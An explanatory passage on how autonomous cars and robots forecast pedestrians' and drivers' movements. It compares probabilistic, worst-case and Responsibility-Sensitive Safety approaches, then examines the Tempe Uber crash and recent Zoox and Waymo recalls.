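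The 1 per cent limit is also 100 times the car's threshold, and it applies to each moment of the path separately. A path with five moments at 0.8 per cent would pass, although its total risk could reach 4 per cent. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this approximation is optimistic, but say that the drone can replan as the risk becomes clearer. Replanning works for dangers that develop gradually, but if a pedestrian walks straight along the pavement and then turns into the road, her movements would justify high confidence in the drone's predictions until she turns.

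### Guarantees that do not depend on a likely path

Worst-case reachability analysis computes everywhere an agent could physically be at each future moment, given limits on its speed and acceleration, and the robot stays out of all those places. This doesn't require estimating how likely each movement is. Fisac and colleagues apply this kind of analysis to the drone itself. They calculate in advance how far wind and its own momentum could push it off its planned path, then treat it as occupying that whole area. They use probabilities only for the person, because avoiding everywhere the person could reach would leave the drone very little room.

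Planning for the worst case can be very restrictive. Someone who can walk one metre per second in any direction could be anywhere in a circle of about 28 square metres after three seconds. Even in a sparse crowd, with one person for every ten square metres, about three people could reach any given point in the room in that time.

Roads have the same problem. Suppose a pedestrian at the kerb could be in a car's path within one second. The car needs half a second to respond and can then brake at 7 metres per second squared. If she steps out when the car is one second away, it can stop in time only if it is travelling at 7 metres per second (about 25 kilometres an hour) or less. A car that guarded against the worst case would have to slow to that speed for everyone standing at the kerb.

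Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules that the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed in 2017, gives up protection against everything that is physically possible. It requires a car to be safe as long as others behave within reasonable limits. For example, a car following another in the same lane must keep at least this distance:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2c

Here *v* is the speed of the car behind and *u* the speed of the car in front. The car behind takes a time ρ to respond, during which it might still accelerate at *a*, and then brakes at *b* or harder. The rule assumes that the car in front never brakes harder than *c*.

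Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, about 45 miles an hour, with ρ = 0.5, *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *c* = 8. The car behind must then stay about 40 metres back. If the car in front could hit something and stop instantly, the last term would disappear and the distance would be about 65 metres. On a busy road, other drivers would keep moving into a gap that long, and the car behind would keep falling back.

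| Approach | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on the probability of collision | Collisions are no more common than the limit allows | The probabilities are right, even for rare movements |
| Worst-case reachability | No collision, whatever the others do | The sensors see everyone, and the physical limits are right |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | The car does not cause a collision | The sensors see everyone, and the limits on reasonable behaviour are well chosen |

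With the rules, a car does not need to infer why another driver is braking, but someone still has to decide how much braking is reasonable to expect. If the car in front brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the safe distance in the example rises by 5 metres, and a car following at 40 metres could hit it. The rules guarantee only that a car following them will not be to blame for a crash, and it may still be in one because someone else broke a rule. The last two approaches also depend on knowing where other people are and how they are moving, and a car in Tempe failed at this.

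### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. An automated driving system was in control, with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It therefore never correctly predicted where she was going.

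The system forecast each object's path from its class and earlier positions. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would usually follow the lane. It assigned no goal to an unknown object and assumed the object would stay where it was. Whenever the system changed an object's class, it ignored the object's earlier positions.

| Seconds before impact | What the system took her for | Where it expected her to go |
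|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Alternately nowhere and along that lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but already partly in the car's lane |
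| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

These rules left no way to predict that she was crossing. Just after a change of class, the system had no earlier position to compare with her latest one, so it treated her as standing still. Once it had kept the same class long enough to build up a history, it predicted that she would follow the lane. The system could use measured speed to predict crossing away from a crosswalk only for an object it consistently classed as a pedestrian. The NTSB says the design did not consider jaywalking pedestrians. In terms of inverse planning, the possible goals the system considered for her did not include crossing the road there.

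At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 74 metres from where it would hit her. By simple arithmetic, it could have stopped in about 42 metres within its normal braking limits. At 1.5 seconds, it treated her as a stationary object and planned to steer to the right of her, but she kept walking, and 0.3 seconds later it could no longer steer around her. Avoiding her now required harder braking than the system allowed. In such an emergency, the system was designed to hold back for one second to check that the danger was real or let the operator take over. Then, 0.2 seconds before hitting her at 39 miles an hour, the car sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually.

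Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The worry was reasonable, since a car that keeps braking for nothing has much the same problem as a freezing robot. But the delay came when the forecast was least reliable, because the system had reclassified her many times within a few seconds. A method like that of Fisac and colleagues would probably have treated those changes as a sign that its model was failing, and a wider forecast would have included the car's own lane much earlier.

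After the crash, Uber changed the system to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes. It also removed the delay and allowed hard braking even when this could not prevent a crash but only make it less severe. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber replayed the sensor data through its September 2018 software and said that this version classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. This was the company's own simulation, and its engineers already knew about the crash when they changed the software. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms without the delay, but it was then testing at no more than 25 miles an hour.

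### Recent misjudgements

A more recent crash shows that a system can recognise another road user correctly and still be wrong about what that person will do. On 8 April 2025, an empty robotaxi owned by Amazon's Zoox collided with a car in Las Vegas. Nobody was hurt. Carrier Management (2025) reports that the robotaxi predicted the other car would keep moving forward, so it slowed down and steered to the right. But the other car had stopped to let the robotaxi pass.

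Zoox explained the cause to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) says that above 40 miles an hour, the vehicle might make an "inaccurately confident prediction" of what another vehicle would do when that vehicle slowly approached at a right angle and stopped. Zoox recalled 270 vehicles and had updated the software in all of those on public roads by 17 April.

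A driver who approaches slowly may be about to cross or about to give way. If the robotaxi had kept both possibilities open, it could have braked harder and waited to see which was right. Trautman's cafeteria robot did well by expecting people to make room. Here the other driver did make room and a crash still followed, so expecting people to adjust is not enough if the robot is wrong about how they will do it.

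In another recent case, the cars did not need to infer anyone's intention. Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus until its red lights stop flashing, because children may be crossing out of sight. Drivers don't have to estimate how likely that is. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, says that its cars sometimes stopped for a bus and then set off again while its lights were still flashing. It also says that the cars have features to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. Those features may have interfered with the cars' obeying the rule.

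The school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 incidents of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's lawyer saying that five of them happened after Waymo had written to reassure the district about software updates. Another incident happened on 12 January 2026. NTSB investigators had not yet determined the probable cause when they described their inquiry.

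None of this shows that driverless cars are more dangerous than human drivers, who also misread each other and pass stopped school buses. In Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025), Waymo claims to have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. If this is right, the benefit is very large, and the cars probably don't misread pedestrians often.

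But the figure is the company's own, and a fair comparison needs human drivers on similar roads at similar times. The figure is also less certain when it rests on few crashes. If a company's cars had 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 36, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to nearly 60 because of chance alone. Injury figures also leave out conflicts that happened to injure no one. A car that passes a school bus when no child is crossing adds nothing to the injury count, although the same action on another day could kill someone.

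### Leaving room for a mistake

An agent that is unsure can choose an action it can undo. It then needs much less confidence than the robot deciding whether to ask, for which one mistake cancelled out ten successes. If a kitchen robot moves leftovers to the fridge by mistake, its owner can take them out again. If the mistake does half as much harm as a correct guess does good, the robot needs to be only 33 per cent sure before moving the leftovers, but it would need to be far surer before throwing them away.

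Slowing down early is the closest thing a car has to a reversible action. Slowing from 45 to 30 miles an hour cuts its hard-braking distance from about 29 metres to 13, and the car can speed up again if the pedestrian stays on the kerb. Braking also suits more of the pedestrian's possible intentions than steering does. In Tempe, the plan to steer right could work only if the woman stood still, whereas early braking would have protected her whether she stopped, kept going or turned back.

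Designers also have to choose what the agent does when it has no good forecast. Stopping is the usual fallback, but it is safe only in some places. Zoox reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) that its vehicles sometimes crossed a lane line near junctions and could stop in front of oncoming traffic, where another driver might not notice or react. A car about to enter a junction may do better to clear it before stopping. The car therefore has to plan its fallback along with its route, so that it never enters a stretch of road where it can neither continue nor safely stop.

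Two cautious agents can also block each other, as when two robots meet in a narrow passage and each waits for the other to move. Hayler and colleagues include a narrow tunnel in their coordination tests for this reason, and they note that deployed Waymo cars have had similar trouble breaking ties. It would help if each robot waited a random time before moving, because one would usually start first and the other could see it. But the robots would also need to back off if they started together.

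Handing the decision to a person is a fallback only if the person has time to make it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the Tempe crash or make it less severe. It named the operator's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. People tend to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works, and Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. The system alerted the operator only 0.2 seconds before the impact, although its classification of the pedestrian had been changing for several seconds. An alert at the first change would have given the operator more time, but it would also have produced more false alarms, which people learn to ignore.

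Remote staff have the same problem if a car requests their help in the middle of an emergency, but they can be more useful once it has stopped. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) concerns vehicles that could lose track of a person right beside them. In it, Zoox describes a separate system that detects impacts and alerts its remote guidance team. Team members can then check whether anyone is near the vehicle before it moves again, but they cannot prevent the first impact.
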